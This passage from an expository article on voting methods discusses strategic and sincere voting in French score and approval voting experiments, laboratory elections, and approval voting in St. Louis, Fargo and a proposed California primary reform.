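| Gave all five major candidates a top or bottom score | 18% | 8.7% |
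| Used both the top and the bottom score | 83.5% | 65.0% |

The scores for major candidates are a fairer test of strategic voting, because a score for a candidate who can't win doesn't affect the result, so a strategic voter has no reason to avoid a moderate score there. More than four fifths of voters with the shorter scale, and more than nine tenths with the longer one, gave at least one major candidate a moderate score. The true number of strategic voters may be even lower than the table suggests, since a sincere voter who sorts the candidates into only two levels also uses only the top and bottom scores.

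If 18 percent of the larger bloc in the 55–45 example exaggerated, about ten voters would lower B's score from 8 to 0. B's total would fall from 710 to 630, still ahead of A's 550. A would win only if at least 21 voters, or 38 percent of the bloc, exaggerated. B, the sincere winner, would therefore still win at the rate of extreme ballots found in Hérouville, provided that voters behaved the same way when their scores decided an election.

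That proviso is important because the experimental ballots didn't elect anyone, so participants had nothing to gain by exaggerating. Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic voting if a country adopted the method, since parties and journalists would explain how to use a ballot most effectively.

Evidence from official votes suggests that the frankness isn't only a product of mock elections. Baujard and Lebon, in *Not-so-strategic voters*, estimated that less than 7 percent of first-round votes in 2017 were insincere strategic votes. When voters had to choose between expressing their preference and influencing the result, they were twice as likely to choose expression. Baujard and Laslier (2025), in *La participation des citoyens aux expérimentations sur les modes de scrutin*, add that participants' reactions drew researchers' attention to how much voters care about expressing themselves.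 However, a strategic voter in an official French election has to abandon her favourite. Voters who refuse to do that might still be quite willing to exaggerate on a score ballot, where they can give their favourite the top score.

Voters who rate candidates sincerely can lose influence if others use the whole scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, 35 percent of voters didn't use both ends. Nearly everyone gave some candidate a 0, so most of these voters didn't give anyone a 5. A voter whose scores run from 0 to 3 has three fifths as much influence over a contest between her best and worst candidates as someone who uses the full range.

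Suppose the smaller bloc in the 55–45 example thinks that no politician deserves more than a 4. Its members give C a 4, B a 2 and A a 0, while the larger bloc uses the full scale. The totals are then 550 for A, 530 for B and 180 for C, so A wins. Although no one voted strategically, the voters with ten times as much at stake lost because they rate politicians harshly.

Whether this is a defect depends on why voters hold back. Sylvain Spinelli, who leads a French association that campaigns for score voting, compares holding back to "abstaining just a bit". If voters do it because they care little about the result, their ballots contain information about stakes that normalization would erase. Baujard and colleagues think instead that many participants graded candidates as a teacher grades pupils, according to what each one deserved. A voter who thinks two candidates both deserve low marks can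 still have a great deal at stake in which of them wins, so a low top score is poor evidence that she doesn't care. Researchers can't distinguish the two explanations from the ballots alone.

### The 2022 presidential election

Another weakness of the polling-station experiments is that participants choose to take part. Conservative voters have been less willing to do so, and the stations are often unusual. For the 2022 election, the researchers therefore added an online survey of a sample chosen to represent the French population. Lebon, Baujard and colleagues report in *Dataset Description* that 1,972 people completed it in the ten days up to the first round. All of them filled in an approval ballot, then 1,002 scored the candidates from −1 to 4 and the other 970 graded them in words under majority judgment.

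Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2025), in *2022 French Presidential Election*, found that approval voting, score voting and majority judgment would have elected the same winner as the official method. Two of the three alternatives also ranked the other candidates in much the same order as the official vote. French experiments since 2002 had usually found larger changes. Baujard and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift in how voters see the candidates.

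A polling-station experiment in Strasbourg, which Igersheim (2022), in *Voter Autrement 2022, Protocole In Situ Strasbourg*, describes, shows how different the picture can look in one place. Of the 1,909 people who voted at two stations there, 933 took part. Mélenchon had won 42 percent of the official vote at these stations, almost twice his national share, and he came first under every method. Below him, the order changed considerably:

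| | Official vote at the two stations | Approvals, 864 voters | Total score, 443 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 41.9% (1st) | 63.0% (1st) | 853 (1st) |
| Emmanuel Macron | 25.8% (2nd) | 37.7% (3rd) | 411 (3rd) |
| Marine Le Pen | 9.5% (3rd) | 10.3% (9th) | −171 (10th) |
| Yannick Jadot | 6.8% (4th) | 45.5% (2nd) | 534 (2nd) |

Jadot, the Green candidate, had a share of approvals almost seven times his share of official votes. Le Pen gained hardly any supporters beyond those who had voted for her, though the two columns don't cover exactly the same people. Official votes, which name only one candidate, can't distinguish a candidate whom many people like second-best from one whom almost everyone but their own voters rejects.

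Participants in Strasbourg approved an average of 2.8 of the 12 candidates, compared with 2.5 of 11 in Hérouville in 2017 and about 2.6 of 10 in the weighted results from 2012. The number of candidates French voters approve therefore seems fairly stable. Voters also continued to give moderate scores to candidates with a real chance. In 2022, 53 percent gave Mélenchon a score between the two extremes, and 51 percent gave Macron one.

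Baujard and colleagues warn that majority judgment can produce sudden jumps, as Macron's grades in Strasbourg illustrate. His median grade was "insufficient", but 49.1 percent of the 421 voters graded him "passable" or better. If about four more voters had graded him that highly, his median would have risen a full grade. Under score voting, four voters who each raise a candidate by one point add only four points to the total.

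Unlike the earlier experiments, the 2022 survey also asked people for their "sincere" opinion of each candidate from 0 to 20, separately from the ballots. *Voter Autrement 2022* (2026), the dataset published in May 2026, lets anyone check whether individual respondents changed their ratings when asked to vote. This is the closest the French experiments come to comparing ballots with utilities. It still compares one rating with another, because an opinion of 14 out of 20 has no more fixed a meaning than a score does, and the survey did not ask respondents to choose between lotteries.

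### Elections in the laboratory

In experiments where participants' pay depends on who wins, researchers can compare each ballot with the voter's known payoffs, which is impossible in a real election.

Forsythe and colleagues ran series of three-candidate elections under plurality, approval voting or the Borda count. They told all participants how the payoffs were distributed, and some groups held a non-binding poll before each vote. Most participants voted strategically. Forsythe and colleagues report that ballots usually fitted some voting equilibrium, and that by the end of a series most ballots in a group fitted the same one, though different groups settled on different equilibria. This supports Myerson and Weber's theory, including its implication that preferences alone don't determine who wins. Two candidates came to dominate under plurality, while approval voting and the Borda count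 often produced close races among all three.

Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules*, also found that participants voted strategically when they could work out how. In the experiment, candidates had positions on a line, and participants preferred those nearest their own. The assumption that everyone maximizes expected payoff predicted individual ballots very well under approval voting and one-round plurality. It predicted them poorly in two-round elections, where a voter must consider who will face whom in the runoff. When the calculation became too demanding, participants used rules of thumb or voted sincerely.

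These results seem to conflict with the moderate ballots from France, for several possible reasons. Laboratory participants lose money if they vote badly, while the French participants risked nothing. Laboratory participants also vote in small groups, where one ballot is much more likely to matter than in a presidential election, and they can learn from repeated votes. Their candidates are only labels attached to payments, which removes most of the reasons for voting expressively, such as rewarding a candidate's honesty or showing disgust at another's speeches.

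Igersheim, Baujard and colleagues (2016) directly compared voting in the laboratory and at polling stations in *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting*. Laboratory participants, who had money at stake, used the different score scales in similar ways, but voters at the polling stations in 2012 did not. Igersheim and colleagues suggest that people interpret scores, especially negative ones, differently when they judge real candidates. This explanation fits the French evidence better than the idea that negative numbers confuse voters, since confusion should have appeared in the laboratory too.

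Even when experimenters set the payments, they don't know participants' utilities exactly. Someone who earns 10 euros if A wins and 8 if B wins may dislike risk or care what the other participants earn, so where B falls between her best and worst candidates may differ from what the payments imply. Laboratory elections show that ordinary people can find strategic approval ballots when the stakes and everyone's preferences are clear, but not how often voters would bother to do so in a public election with millions of ballots.

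### Approval voting in public elections

Fargo, North Dakota, and St. Louis, Missouri, have used approval voting in elections for public office, where voters had a reason to think about strategy because their ballots counted. North Dakota banned the method in 2025, ending its use in Fargo. St. Louis voters adopted it in 2020, and since 2021 the city has used it in primaries to decide which candidates advance to the general election.

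Supporters often compare approval percentages with those from ordinary elections, but the two measure different things. California Approves' *Approval Voting Primary Measure Filed with California Attorney General* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns for the method, notes that a mayoral candidate in St. Louis advanced with only 32 percent before the reform, and that the figures since have been 57 and 68 percent. When voters choose one name, the candidates' shares must add up to 100 percent. Approval shares can add up to much more, so the leader's share will usually rise even if nobody's opinion of the leader has changed.

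We can calculate the average number of approvals per ballot from published totals. If four candidates' shares add up to 150 percent, the average is 1.5. If every voter approved at least one candidate, at least half approved exactly one. We would need the individual ballots to find the exact proportion, and even those wouldn't explain why these voters approved only one candidate.

A voter who approves only one candidate may be applying any of the approval thresholds described earlier, or she may be choosing one name out of habit, unaware that the rules have changed. Whether her ballot records her preferences depends on which explanation is right, but researchers can't learn her utilities or her forecast of the result from a secret ballot. They could ask her about both in a survey, but she would have little reason to answer carefully.

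California may provide a much larger test. In the state's June 2026 primary for governor, 61 candidates ran and each voter could choose only one. The two who advanced had 28 and 24.6 percent, so almost half of the voters had chosen somebody else. Under a proposal from California Approves, voters in primaries for state and congressional offices could approve as many candidates as they liked, and the two with the most approvals would advance. The proposal would not change presidential primaries or general elections. Winger reported in November 2026 that the campaign had permission to start collecting signatures (*California Initiative for Approval Voting*, 2026). It has 180 days to collect the 546,651 it needs and is aiming for the November 2028 ballot.

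California Approves argues that a candidate with 51 percent support would no longer be safe from a rival who could reach 55 or 60 percent approval. Such a rival would finish ahead in the primary, but the candidate with 51 percent could still win the office, because both could advance and voters would then choose between them one-on-one.

In the 55–45 example, A always gets more sincere approvals than C, so A always advances. A then beats either opponent if the same people vote in the general election. The approvals would decide only whether A faces B or C, even if all 100 voters approved B.
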